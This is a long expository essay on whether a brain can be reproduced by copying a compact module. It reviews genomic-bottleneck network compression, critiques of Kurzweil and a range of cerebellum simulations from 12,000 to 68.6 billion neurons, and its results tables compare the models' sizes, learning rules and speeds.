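Wolfram's rule makes a complicated pattern that doesn't do anything, whereas a newborn animal's brain can already guide behavior. Spiders build webs without being taught, and young turtles head for the sea as soon as they hatch. A short description therefore has to produce circuits that work, which is harder than producing intricate ones.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, called the gap between a small genome and a large brain the genomic bottleneck. He argued that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome rather than produced by clever learning methods. He thought animals are born with highly structured connections that let them learn quickly, whereas artificial networks need enormous numbers of labelled examples. This conflicts with Kurzweil's view that a newborn's connections are largely random within genetic limits. Kurzweil's argument requires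 the innate design to be small, and Zador agrees that it is, but he also thinks it contains a good deal of specific ability.

Whether a genome has room to specify every neural connection depends on the size of the nervous system. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares the worm *C. elegans* with the human cortex. The worm has 302 neurons, and a table with one bit for every possible connection between them needs about 90,000 bits. Its genome has room for about 200 million, enough to list every connection. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that the human cortex would need at least 10¹⁵ bits, which is 100,000 to a million times more than the genome could hold. The human genome can therefore supply only rules for making the connections.

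A simple rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size, and a repeated column saves information in a similar way. Shuvaev and colleagues accept that repeated modules can explain how neurons in the retina and visual cortex come to respond to particular patches of a scene. They deny that such stereotyped modules can directly encode specialised knowledge, such as a spider's ability to build a web or a rat's innate fear of the smell of a fox, so they looked for compact rules that could encode it.

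Their method uses two artificial networks. A large one represents the brain and does a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. A much smaller one represents the genome. Every neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces the whole large network. The researchers trained the large network briefly on its task, trained the small one to approximate the resulting connection strengths, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle hundreds of times.

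The digit network had 636,010 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and reached about 98% accuracy after ordinary training. A "genome" of 1,973 parameters, 322 times smaller, produced a network that scored 94% before any further training. A genome of 613 parameters gave 79%. On colour photographs, a 92-fold compression gave 76%, compared with 89% for the fully trained network. For the video game *BeamRider*, performance was nearly perfect from the first game even with the network compressed about 3,500-fold. The network controlling a simulated running cheetah was harder to compress, and the most detailed tests used a genome only about five times smaller than the network.

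These results support Kurzweil's belief that a small genome can describe a capable network. The compression falls well short of what the human cortex would need, but the method should do better on larger networks because the labels lengthen slowly as neurons are added. Only 34 binary digits are needed to give each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons its own label.

One control experiment bears on his claim that random numbers can replace the differences between modules. Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths generated for the digit network, which kept the overall mix of strong and weak connections but destroyed their arrangement. Accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, but the shuffled network learned much faster than one with ordinary random strengths. Random variation with the right mix of strengths therefore helped the network learn, but its innate ability depended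 on which connection had which strength.

A supporter of Kurzweil can answer that training restores whatever shuffling removes, and for this task it does. In the photograph experiments, compression let networks start at a higher level, but they then improved at the same rate as the others. Results on new tasks were mixed. A digit genome slightly slowed the learning of clothing images, while one made from photographs helped a network learn house numbers. On this evidence, a modeller who leaves out innate structure would need more training but would not permanently lose the ability. It is unknown whether that holds for abilities that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

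The model is also a poor guide to finding the brain's own rules. Each small network learned from a large one already trained on the task. What the large network learned then altered the genome, which does not happen in biology. *Complex computation from developmental priors* calls it a mystery how development turns a genome into specific, useful circuits, and says that attempts to evolve networks artificially have not reproduced this process.

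### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review*. They agreed that computers would get faster but doubted that understanding of the brain would keep up. In passages reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, they argued that each advance in understanding a natural system requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this the complexity brake. They added that neuroscience progresses irregularly, with long periods of laboratory work between unpredictable insights.

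Allen and Greaves gave the example of neural variation, which researchers find more of the more closely they look, according to the extract in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). They contrasted the brain with a computer's memory, where billions of identical transistors sit in regular arrays, and argued that evolution and environment had refined every neural circuit individually.

Kurzweil answered in the same magazine that this was impossible because a separate design for every circuit would take up hundreds of trillions of bytes, more than the genome can hold. His argument works against the idea that evolution refined each circuit separately, but it doesn't rule out refinement by the environment, which Allen and Greaves had also mentioned and which needs no space in the genome.

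He also relied on the Human Genome Project, as he often does. It had sequenced about 1% of the genome after roughly half its planned time, and critics took that as a sign of failure. But 1% is only seven doublings away from 100%, and the project finished early. Novella had already explained that this precedent may mislead because the last tenth of the genome was about as hard to read as the first, so better machines sped up the whole job. In other problems, each improvement is harder than the one before, and faster tools only keep up with the growing difficulty. His example was speech recognition, which was then improving slowly. Neural networks have since made it far more accurate, so the example now shows how a new method can overcome this kind of slowdown.

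The neuroscientist Christof Koch and the biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb later made similar criticisms. Koch's 2013 review of *How to Create a Mind*, quoted in Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year*, says that data about the brain accumulate exponentially while understanding grows at less than a linear rate. Koch noted that basic questions about cortical circuits that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel posed in 1962 remained unanswered fifty years later. Loeb compared neuroscience to astronomy, where rockets improved but astronomers enlarged the known universe faster than rockets could cross it. His *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (2015) says that chips could soon have as many transistors as the brain has neurons, but that neuroscientists now regard each neuron as vastly more complex than a transistor.

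Kurzweil has an answer to Loeb's point in a list of replies to critics, part of which appears in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*. He accepts that real neurons are more complex than those in artificial networks, but says that simulations of brain regions use realistic neurons. He also claims that effective models exist for several dozen regions. Some simulations do use realistic neurons, but the human-sized cerebellum that Yamaura and colleagues built uses simplified point neurons.

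None of the critics measured how fast understanding grows. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the 2011 article as a chain of premises and concludes that the article's qualitative claims cannot show that progress will be too slow. Slow progress could still reach the goal by a given date if the goal is close enough. Myers had pointed out the same gap in Kurzweil's case. A prediction from exponential growth needs a starting value and a target, and Kurzweil had supplied neither for knowledge of the brain.

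According to AI Impacts, Allen believed that software for human-level intelligence could come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that duplication gets around the brake because scanners let people simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this argument. They pointed out that nobody could simulate a bird's flight from a diagram of its anatomy alone, because a modeller also has to know how the parts behave. Cannon can accept this, since knowing how each part behaves takes much less understanding than knowing how the whole brain thinks.

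### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether better data would produce understanding. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed its surface and traced every wire, producing the equivalent of a complete connectome for its 3,510 transistors. A simulation built from this map was accurate enough to run old games, and it made it possible to see the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip as it started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and applied standard neuroscience methods.

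They first analyzed the chip's wiring with a program that looks for cell types in connectomes. It sorted some of the transistors into groups with different roles, although the chip contains only one physical type. Next they disabled transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 affected only one or two games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that happened to be necessary for some games and not others, but a careless experimenter might have announced a "*Donkey Kong* transistor".

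Recordings of the chip's activity were misleading in other ways. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel, just as neurons in the visual system respond to features of a scene, but none of the ones the researchers displayed played a direct role in setting that brightness. When the researchers averaged activity over small areas of the chip, they found rhythms like those of brain tissue, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for which areas influence others found some real connections but missed an obvious one. The most successful method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The researchers still learned little from it about how the chip processes information.

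The experiment supports Allen and Greaves on understanding a system and Cannon on copying one. Popular methods applied to complete data did not reveal how the chip works. Yet the simulation worked without them, because its builders had the full wiring diagram and knew exactly what a transistor does. Neuroscientists do not have such exact knowledge of neurons, which behave partly at random and come in hundreds of types.

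The result is awkward for the modular-redundancy argument. The chip should have been an easy case, because it has one kind of element and contains circuits that engineers designed as modules, but the methods did not recover the modules or what they do. Anyone who plans to repeat the cortex's module must first identify it, and the methods failed at that step on the chip.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that their test has limits. They used the methods naively and recorded only the start-up of each game. Disabling transistors might have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single operation. A researcher with a good hypothesis could also look for a particular circuit, such as one that adds, instead of waiting for it to emerge from the data. They remark that guessing a model and correcting it by experiment can work if the brain is simple, but may never arrive at the answer if it isn't. Kurzweil's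 pattern recogniser is a guess of this kind.

### What a scaled-up circuit may leave out

Koch wrote that brains are not built from "billions of identical LEGO blocks" but from hundreds of distinct types of nerve cell, joined by elaborate wiring rules. As stated, this objection is not exact enough to refute Kurzweil, because a module can contain many types of cell. If each of a thousand types took a hypothetical 10,000 bytes to describe, the total of 10 million bytes would still fit within his allowance for the brain.

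Suppose an engineer models one module accurately, copies it until the model is full size, varies the copies at random and trains the result. The engineer has left out something important if real tissue has a feature that the model lacks, the brain's performance depends on that feature, and neither the random variation nor the training reproduces it. Critics often show that the first condition holds and assume the other two. Four kinds of feature might meet all three conditions, and each requires different evidence.

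Two copies of a module, such as two patches of cortex or cerebellum, may differ in their mix of cells, their internal wiring or how their synapses change. Differences that arise by chance would vary from one animal to the next. If researchers find the same difference at the same place in many animals, from an early age and before relevant experience, it is part of the innate design, and a modeller can't reproduce it with random numbers. To learn whether the difference matters, a modeller can train one version that includes it and another that gives every patch the same average circuit, then compare the two. The shuffling experiment on digit networks is a small, artificial example of this test.

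A module's description doesn't specify which distant regions its copies connect to, which was Novella's main complaint about repetition. The missing information could be small. For 400 regions there are 159,600 possible one-way connections between pairs, so a rough map would take up about 160,000 bytes at one byte per connection. Connections between individual neurons in different regions would take far more space, and the genome could specify those only by rules. Kurzweil could add the rough map to his design without exceeding the genome's capacity, but he would have to measure it, because copying the module will not produce it. To test whether the map matters, researchers could build two models from the same modules, one with the measured map and one with random connections of the same number and length. If the model with random connections learns as well, the map is unimportant.

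Models of spiking neurons usually leave out neuromodulators, which are chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that alter how whole circuits respond. They also leave out glia, the brain's other main class of cell, some of which influence synapses. It is well established that neuromodulators can matter in small animals. In crabs, the same few neurons that control the stomach produce different rhythms depending on which chemicals reach them, so a wiring diagram alone could not predict the rhythm. Kurzweil can reply that a model might reproduce the effect without simulating every molecule, by adding a few variables, such as one that makes all the neurons in a region easier to excite. Researchers can test this by changing a chemical while leaving the wiring alone, or by blocking signals from glia, and seeing whether the simple model predicts the change in activity and learning. Loeb expects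 such work to keep revealing details that no one has thought to include.

A standard circuit lacks what a person has learned, but for a machine with human abilities this matters only if training cannot supply equivalent knowledge. A fair test would train the scaled-up circuit on roughly what a child experiences and compare its abilities with a child's at each age. Success would show that Kurzweil's plan works, but failure would be harder to interpret, since the fault might lie in the training or in something else the circuit leaves out.

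Gary Marcus's review of *How to Create a Mind* bears on that trial. He remarked that programmers had tried many systems like Kurzweil's, often with poor results, which implied that layers of trained pattern recognisers were not enough. Artificial networks with many layers of similar units soon became far more capable, so his evidence is much weaker than it was in 2012. Their success has not shown that the cortex works the same way. If anything, it strengthens Marcus's complaint that the theory was hardly new, because an idea general enough to cover both the 1980 vision model and later networks explains little about what is special in brain tissue. Zador's comparison also still applies to the proposed trial, because networks that learn from vast collections of examples have not shown that a blank cortex could learn from a child's much smaller experience.

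### Whether any computer could do it

Miguel Nicolelis, a Duke University neuroscientist known for connecting animals' brains to robotic arms, went further, telling *MIT Technology Review* in 2013 that "the brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it." In his view, consciousness comes from unpredictable interactions among billions of cells, much as stock prices come from the decisions of many traders. If he is right, neither more accurate modules nor a perfect scan would let engineers reproduce the brain.

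Unpredictable systems can still be computable. Weather forecasts lose their accuracy after a couple of weeks because small errors in the starting measurements grow, but the same programs keep producing realistic weather. A brain model might likewise fail to predict what a particular person will do next month and still behave as a person could. That would be enough for a machine with general human abilities. Even an exact copy of an individual would diverge from the original as the two had different experiences, and most people who hope for such a copy would accept that.

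In *The Relativistic Brain* (2015), Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel further argue that the brain computes partly with continuous electromagnetic fields, which its own activity generates and which act back on its neurons, and that no digital machine can simulate this. Digital computers cannot store a continuous quantity exactly, but they routinely calculate electromagnetic fields to whatever precision an engineer needs. Brain tissue is also noisy, so it is unlikely to depend on unlimited precision. If fields do affect thought, ordinary spiking models omit them too, and adding them would take considerably more computing. Nicolelis would have to identify a process in the brain that no algorithm can approximate closely enough to preserve its function in order to establish that the brain is not computable, and no one has found such a process.

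## What the cerebellum simulations did

In his 2007 talk, Kurzweil said that the cerebellum "has been reverse engineered", and that a simulation had produced results similar to the real organ's on tests of skill formation. He named no researchers, but the University of Texas model he describes elsewhere fits the one used in *Timing Mechanisms in the Cerebellum* (Medina, Garcia and colleagues, 2000). That model had 12,000 granule cells and learned to blink at the right moment. The Texas group later built a version with a million granule cells, and a Japanese team simulated a cerebellum of human size, so there is now direct evidence of what happens when such a model is made larger.

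### Eyelid conditioning

In eyelid conditioning, an experimenter plays a tone and delivers a puff of air to a rabbit's eye at the end of it. An untrained rabbit blinks at the puff but not at the tone. After many pairings, it closes its eye during the tone, before the puff arrives. Pavlov studied this kind of learning in dogs.

The animal learns when to blink as well as whether to. If the puff comes 250 ms after the tone begins, the eyelid closes early in the tone, and if it comes after 750 ms, the eyelid closes later. Rabbits fail to learn if the interval is as short as about 100 ms or longer than about 1,500 ms. Once a rabbit has learned to blink, the response fades if the experimenter keeps playing the tone without the puff, which psychologists call extinction. When the pairings resume, the blink returns much faster than the rabbit first learned it.

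A modeller therefore has several results to match. The task also suits simulations of the cerebellum because researchers know where the signals enter and leave. Li, Hausknecht and colleagues (2012), in *Using a million cell simulation of the cerebellum*, explain that mossy fibres carry the tone, climbing fibres carry the puff, and neurons in one of the deep nuclei drive the learned blink. So the modeller can send suitable spikes along the simulated fibres and treat the activity of the simulated deep nuclei as the eyelid's movement, without simulating an ear or an eye.

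*Machine Learning Capabilities of a Simulated Cerebellum* (Hausknecht, Li and colleagues) describes how the circuit learns according to the classic theory. When the puff arrives, the climbing fibre fires and weakens the parallel-fibre synapses that were active shortly before. The next time the tone plays, the Purkinje cell fires more slowly, which lets the deep nuclei close the eyelid. The pause in its firing also strengthens the synapses between mossy fibres and the deep nuclei, so the tone comes to drive the deep nuclei more strongly.

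This leaves the timing unexplained, because one might expect a steady tone to excite the same granule cells throughout. In the simulation by Medina and colleagues, different sets of granule cells were active at different times during the tone. As a simplified example, suppose that a tone lasts 500 ms and five groups of granule cells take turns, each firing for 100 ms. The climbing fibre fires at the end of the tone, so it weakens only the synapses of the last group. On later trials, the Purkinje cell fires normally for 400 ms and then slows, and the eyelid closes just before the puff.

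Golgi cells may make the granule cells fire in turn, because the feedback between the two types keeps changing which granule cells can fire. In *A spiking network model for passage-of-time representation in the cerebellum*, Yamazaki and Tanaka (2007) found that their model needed cells that add up their input over a long time and random connections between granule and Golgi cells. With both, a tone set off a sequence of active granule cell groups that did not repeat, so the group active at any moment indicated how long the tone had lasted. Later experiments have challenged parts of this mechanism, but most of the large cerebellum models depend on it.

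### What the Texas simulation predicted

The Texas group gave a program the known ratios between cell types, the number of connections each type makes and receives, and the directions in which the axons run. The program generated the individual connections from these rules, not from the traced wiring of an actual cerebellum. The model used point neurons, and synapses could change at both of the sites involved in learning. The network had over 250,000 synapses, and an hour of simulated training took about ten hours on a workstation of the time.

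This method is close to Kurzweil's view of the genome, in which a few rules and some random variation are enough to specify a circuit. The simulation gives that view some support, because a network wired according to rules learned a task that animals learn.

The simulation's predictions are better evidence than its ability to reproduce known results, because a modeller can usually adjust a simulation until it fits known data. In *Cerebellar mechanisms for motor learning*, Medina describes two predictions that the group later tested in animals. One was that if the synapses onto Purkinje cells control when the blink occurs, destroying part of the cerebellar cortex should disturb the blink in a particular way. The researchers made small lesions in the cortex with an electric current and found the predicted disturbance.

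The other prediction explained why a lost response returns so quickly. In the simulation, extinction reversed the changes at the Purkinje cells, but the synapses in the deep nuclei kept some of their changes from training, which retraining could build on. The group tested this by temporarily disconnecting the cerebellar cortex at different stages of extinction and retraining. With the cortex disconnected, any response to the tone had to come from the deep nuclei, so the researchers could see how much learning remained there. Medina reports that the results confirmed the prediction.

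Kurzweil was therefore right that researchers had modelled a cerebellar circuit and tested the model seriously. However, the tests covered only one reflex, which is less than the term "skill formation" suggests. Li and colleagues, who include one of the original modellers, write that the simulation reproduced many but not all features of eyelid conditioning. Its most obvious failure was with long delays. It responded poorly when the puff came 1,000 ms after the start of the tone, and learned essentially nothing at 1,150 ms, an interval at which rabbits can learn.

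The circuit diagram was also incomplete. *Feedback inhibition underlies new computational functions of cerebellar interneurons* describes a connection, observed in slices of tissue, from Purkinje cells back to some of the stellate and basket cells that inhibit them. In the Texas simulation without this connection, the activity of the stellate and basket cells was unrelated to the learned blinks. Adding the connection changed the model's predictions about these cells. A simulation can evidently learn the reflex without matching the activity of every type of cell.

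### From 12,000 granule cells to a million

Li and colleagues wanted to know which of the simulation's failures came from its small size. They increased the number of granule cells about 87 times, to 1,048,576, and kept the same neuron models and learning rules. They had to weaken individual synapses wherever a cell now received many more of them.

The larger number allowed more realistic wiring. Each Purkinje cell in a real cerebellum receives input from roughly 80,000 granule cells. The small model had 1/160 of the observed ratio, and the new one had about a third of it, with 32,768 granule cells for each of 32 Purkinje cells. But each granule cell contacted only one Purkinje cell, whereas a real parallel fibre crosses many.

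The researchers simulated the tone by increasing the activity of 50 of the 1,024 mossy fibres, 20 of them throughout the tone and 30 only briefly. They used the total number of spikes from eight deep-nucleus cells in 5 ms windows as the position of the eyelid.

| Interval between tone and puff | 12,000 granule cells | 1,048,576 granule cells | Rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | no learning | no learning | no learning |
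| 250 ms | reliable blinks | reliable blinks | learn |
| 750 ms | reliable blinks | reliable blinks | learn |
| 1,000 ms | unreliable blinks | more reliable blinks | learn |
| 1,150 ms | almost no learning | no learning | learn |

The larger model also failed at 1,500 ms, so an 87-fold increase in granule cells had improved performance at only one interval. Hausknecht and colleagues later reported that the million-cell model could learn delays of up to 1,500 ms, which conflicts with these results unless the model had changed.

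A change to the wiring helped more with long intervals. In the dissertation *Timing in the cerebellum* (2015), Li let the Golgi cells of the million-cell model inhibit one another, and the model then matched animals better when the delay was long. One-way connections, in which one Golgi cell inhibited another without being inhibited in return, were especially useful, and the model became much worse at keeping time when Li removed them.

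Kurzweil could fairly say that this improves the module, and that an engineer can then repeat the better version. But it also shows the risk of scaling up too early. If a circuit lacks a connection it needs, a larger version will lack it too, and the million-cell model kept failing at 1,150 ms.

Enlarging the simulation was also harder than Kurzweil had suggested. Hausknecht and colleagues report that "changing the size of the simulation requires a labor intensive re-tuning of parameters" and say this work had kept them from trying other sizes.

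An ordinary program took about 600 seconds to simulate five seconds of activity in the million-cell model. Li and colleagues cut this to nine seconds, or 1.8 times real time, by using a graphics processor, a chip that applies the same calculation to many numbers at once. The original simulation by then took four seconds to cover the same five seconds of activity, so the larger one needed only about twice as long.

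The experiment tested filling out one module more than repeating many. Only the granule layer grew in any important way, and the network still had a single strip of 32 Purkinje cells to control one movement. Li and colleagues suppose that a real module, meaning a strip of cerebellum with a common function, has around 150 million granule cells. By that estimate, the million-cell model contained less than 1% of a module. If the figure applies to people, the human cerebellum has room for a few hundred such modules, far fewer than Kurzweil's ten billion.

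### Other tasks for the same circuit

The modular-redundancy argument depends on one cerebellar circuit being able to do many jobs, given different inputs. Li and colleagues tested something close to this by giving their model a second job, which was to balance a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right.

Mossy fibres carried signals about the pole's angle and movement into the model. Because the task needed two opposing forces, the researchers attached two output networks to the same granule cells. Each was a copy of the one that controlled the eyelid, with its own Purkinje, deep-nucleus and inferior olive cells. One network pushed left and received an error signal if the pole fell left, and the other did the same on the right. The researchers did not change the circuit's internal settings.

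The model learned to balance the pole, but whether it kept the skill depended on how the researchers signalled errors. They first sent an error signal only when the pole had tilted too far to recover. The model balanced the pole on its third attempt, then lost the ability, relearned it and lost it again. This extinction happened because the deep nuclei were busy during successful balancing and inhibited the inferior olive. Climbing fibre activity then fell, which reversed the learned changes at the synapses. When the researchers made error signals more likely the further the pole leaned, some signals continued even during good performance, and the skill lasted.

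Hausknecht and colleagues made the task harder by limiting the length of the cart's track. After eight attempts, the model could keep the pole up for the full million time steps, about 16 minutes. Q-learning, a standard way for programs to learn from reward and punishment, needed nearly a thousand attempts, although the researchers point out that it is far from the best method available.

The same simulator had mixed results on other tasks. It learned to control the speed of a simulated car. For the first 400 episodes it did better than the alternatives that were still learning, but then a conventional controller overtook it. It learned every logical function of two inputs. When it had to tell the sequence B, A, C from A, B, C, it responded strongly to both.

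To recognize handwritten digits, the team trained ten simulators, one per digit, and chose the digit whose simulator responded most strongly. This method correctly identified 80% of 150 test images. A simple one-layer artificial network scored 88% with far less computation, and the digit network that Shuvaev and colleagues used in their genome experiments reached about 98%.

The most informative failure involved a simulated humanoid robot that had to stay upright when a heavy ball hit it. The robot needed to lean forward just before the impact and straighten up afterwards. The model received an exact countdown to the impact. In one version, the researchers calculated the model's errors by comparing the robot's hip angle with a known solution, and the robot stayed up in 68% of 250 trials. In two other versions, the errors came from the robot's own motion sensors, which registered the blow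 about 250 ms after it landed, and the robot fell every time.

The model had learned to predict the late error signals, but it responded around the time they arrived, too late for leaning forward to help. It had no way to trace an error back to what it should have done earlier. Hausknecht and colleagues suggest that other parts of the brain do this, such as the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that many researchers associate with learning from reward.

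These experiments support Kurzweil on one important point. A circuit that the Texas group had tuned only for blinking could learn several unrelated tasks once they changed its inputs and outputs, and copying the output network gave it control of an additional force. But the experiments do not show that more copies would produce more skills on their own. In every task the researchers had to decide which facts the mossy fibres would carry and what would count as an error, and the results for the pole and the robot depended heavily on those decisions. Real brains solve this problem through connections between the cerebellum and other regions, but the model leaves those connections out. Hausknecht and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the nature of these connections.

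### A cerebellum of human size

Yamaura and colleagues ran their human-sized model on the K computer, a Japanese supercomputer with 82,944 processors, and gave each processor one of the square-millimetre tiles. The number of neurons follows from the contents of a tile:

819,200 granule cells + 4,096 stellate cells + 4 × 1,024 basket, Purkinje, Golgi and deep-nucleus cells + 1 inferior olive cell = 827,393 neurons

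827,393 neurons × 82,944 tiles = 68,627,284,992 neurons

That total is very close to the 69 billion neurons of a human cerebellum. It excludes another 1,024 cells per tile that represent the pons and supply the input. The simulation used as many tiles as the machine's processors allowed, and the layout was not based on a survey of a human cerebellum. The 82,944 tiles (288 × 288) would fill a square sheet about 29 centimetres on each side.

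The K computer model has 5.4 trillion synapses, or about 79 per neuron. Under the published connection rules, each Purkinje cell has about 82,000 granule cells within reach and connects to 5% of them. This gives it about 4,100 inputs, roughly a twentieth of the number in a real cerebellum. The model has 65,000 times as many neurons as the million-cell Texas model, but each of its Purkinje cells receives less information because it has only about an eighth as many inputs.

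The achievement was mainly in computing. To test whether a simulation can grow, engineers measure its weak scaling. They enlarge the model and the computer together, keeping the amount of work per processor constant. If weak scaling is perfect, the simulation takes the same time at every size. Yamaura and colleagues measured weak scaling as follows.

| Processors | Neurons | Slowdown factor | Seconds spent on communication |
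|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.85 billion | 456 | 83 |
| 4,096 | 3.4 billion | 459 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 8.3 billion | 429 | 43 |
| 40,000 | 33 billion | 425 | 48 |
| 82,944 | 68.6 billion | 578 | 202 |

The largest run was 36% slower than the one before only because communication between processors took longer. The time spent updating neurons and synapses hardly changed. The team suspected that some neighbouring tiles were on processors far apart in the machine, and that because there were so many processors, they lost time waiting for one another.

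The cerebellum's regular structure made this possible. Its connections within the model are short, so each tile exchanges spikes only with its neighbors, and adding a tile at the edge doesn't add work for tiles in the middle. Yamaura and colleagues call the short connections a strong assumption of their method, which suits only brain regions with few long-range connections.

Kurzweil's claim about scaling is correct in the sense that uniform tissue is easier to simulate at full size than irregular tissue. But weak scaling measures only how long a model takes to run, so the times in the table would be just as good if every tile produced useless activity.

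### How the human-sized model behaved

Yamaura and colleagues first examined the network at rest, with the pons cells firing eight times a second. They compared its firing rates with recordings from rodents.

| Cell type | Model (spikes per second) | Rodents (spikes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Stellate and basket | 14 | 14.9 and 20 |
| Purkinje | 55 | 48.9 and 66.9 |
| Deep nuclei | 27 | 10 and 36.6 |
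| Granule | 1.9 | 0.12, 0.14 and 1.9 |
| Golgi | 0.10 | 7.53 and 2–25 |

Most of these rates are realistic. The Purkinje and deep-nucleus cells also receive a constant current that the modellers chose, so their realistic rates are partly a result of that choice. The granule cells' firing rate matches one of three studies and is more than ten times the rate in the other two.

The simulated Golgi cells fire far too slowly, once every ten seconds, which is a twentieth of the lowest rate in the recordings. This error is especially important because the model relies on Golgi cells to make granule cells fire in turn.

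The researchers then increased the input to 50 spikes a second and checked whether the granule cells still kept time. They gave each granule cell i an activity level z_i, which rises with every spike and fades over about 50 ms, and measured how similar the pattern of activity was at two moments separated by Δt:

similarity = Σ z_i(t) · z_i(t+Δt) ÷ [√Σ z_i(t)² · √Σ z_i(t+Δt)²]

The result is 1 if the same cells are active in the same proportions and 0 if the two groups have no cells in common. For example, if three cells have levels of 2, 1 and 0 at one moment and 0, 1 and 2 later, the similarity is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. In the model, the average similarity fell steadily as the time between the two moments grew. The active group therefore changed gradually and did not return to an earlier state, both of which the timing theory requires.

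The final test used the optokinetic response. The modellers fed in a current that rose and fell smoothly, to represent the moving scene that the eyes should follow. The Purkinje cells fired more slowly as the current rose, ranging between 50 and 80 times a second, and the cells that would command the eyes fired faster as the Purkinje cells slowed. The Purkinje range falls within those recorded in monkeys, cats and mice, although rabbits' Purkinje cells stay between 30 and 50.

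This shows that a plausible signal can pass through the circuit, but not that the model can control an eye, because the simulation did not include an eye and the modellers left out the error signal that climbing fibres carry. They do not say how large a network they used for this test. The published rates are averages over 1,024 cells of each type, the number in a single tile.

The main thing the model lacked was learning, the ability that made the cerebellum interesting in the first place. The software had no rule for changing synapses, so the model could not improve with practice. The group had already simulated learning in a smaller network. Yamazaki and Nagao (2012), in *A Computational Mechanism for Unified Gain and Timing Control in the Cerebellum*, took a model designed for eyelid conditioning and trained it on the optokinetic response. The smaller model reproduced some of the changes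 in firing that accompany learning in animals, and its simulated eye movements grew larger with training.

Even with plasticity added, the human-sized model would have run too slowly to train. It ran 578 times slower than real time, so simulating an hour of brain activity would take about 24 days. Animals need at least a few hours to adapt this reflex, and Yamaura and colleagues describe simulating that as practically impossible.

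They give two reasons for building a model of this size. Different parts of the human cerebellum contribute to different tasks, and complicated tasks probably involve many parts working together, which a small patch cannot show. A full-sized model could also include wiring data from human brains as it becomes available. Both reasons depend on how patches differ and connect, but so far the model uses the same rules in every tile, and none of its published behaviour required 68 billion neurons.

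### Faster models and newer theories

Speed is the easier of these problems to solve. Yamaura and colleagues mention a model of 100,000 neurons that runs in real time on a graphics processor. It learned when to swing a bat at a baseball, though Hausknecht and colleagues observe that this is another form of eyelid conditioning, since the model chose only when to swing. A model with a billion neurons also ran in real time, on Shoubu, a Japanese supercomputer with 1,024 specialised processors. A cat's cerebellum has about a billion neurons, and a human's has nearly 70 times as many.

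In 2020 Yamaura and colleagues expected Fugaku, the successor to the K computer, to simulate their human-sized model in real time. They put Fugaku's computing capability at 100 times the K computer's. That alone would still leave the simulation about 6 times slower than real time, down from 578 times, so they would also have needed more efficient software. They also wanted to add plasticity and more realistic neurons, which would require more computation, because some of the chemical signals involved in learning arise in the branches of the Purkinje cell, which point neurons omit.

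Recent research has focused on how the circuit learns. Geminiani, Casellato and colleagues (2024), in *Mesoscale simulations predict the role of synergistic cerebellar plasticity*, used eyelid conditioning to study how changes at different synapses work together. *A theory of cerebellar learning as spike-based reinforcement learning* (2025) questions the classic view that climbing fibres teach the cerebellum by reporting errors. In reinforcement learning, a learner tries actions and receives rewards or punishments, but is not told what it should have done.

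The 2025 work tests this idea on a modified form of eyelid conditioning. The model can open or close a simulated eyelid at any time during a one-second tone. The puff comes at 500 ms and counts as a punishment only if the eyelid is more than a tenth open. The researchers trained the model ten times, for 500 episodes each. In the Texas experiments the puff arrived whatever the model did, but here the model can avoid the punishment by closing the eyelid in time.

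If this theory is right, the Texas and K computer models have the standard circuit roughly right, but their learning rule is wrong or at least incomplete. An engineer who repeated the module would then repeat the mistake in every copy. Researchers disagree about the learning rule even though they know the cerebellum's module better than any other region's and have simulated its response to the same tone and puff for decades.

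The table compares the main models. Dashes mark details that Yamaura and colleagues do not give in their short account of the cat-sized model.

| Model | Size | Neuron type | Learning | Slowdown factor | Behaviour tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medina and colleagues, 2000 | 12,000 granule cells | point | yes, at two sites | about 10 at first, 0.8 by 2012 | eyelid conditioning |
| Li and colleagues, 2012 | 1.05 million neurons | point | yes, at two sites | 1.8 | eyelid conditioning, pole balancing |
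| Graphics-processor model, 2013 | 100,000 neurons | point | yes | 1 | timing the swing of a bat |
| Cat-sized model on Shoubu | 1 billion neurons | spiking | – | 1 | – |
| Yamaura and colleagues, 2020 | 68.6 billion neurons | point | none | 578 | resting activity, eye reflex without adaptation |

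## What a repeated cerebellar circuit leaves out

The cerebellum is the strongest case for the modular-redundancy argument, because its wiring looks much the same wherever anatomists examine it. If a standard circuit leaves out something important even here, modellers should expect bigger omissions in less regular parts of the brain. Some recent findings concern the circuit itself, which a modeller could correct once and then repeat. The more serious findings concern differences between patches of cerebellum.

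### One circuit and one computation

*Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation* describes a cerebellar input layer conserved across species, in which each granule cell has only two to seven inputs, each from a different mossy fibre. Yamazaki and Nagao reason that because the circuit is so similar throughout the cerebellum, it may use a single mechanism everywhere.

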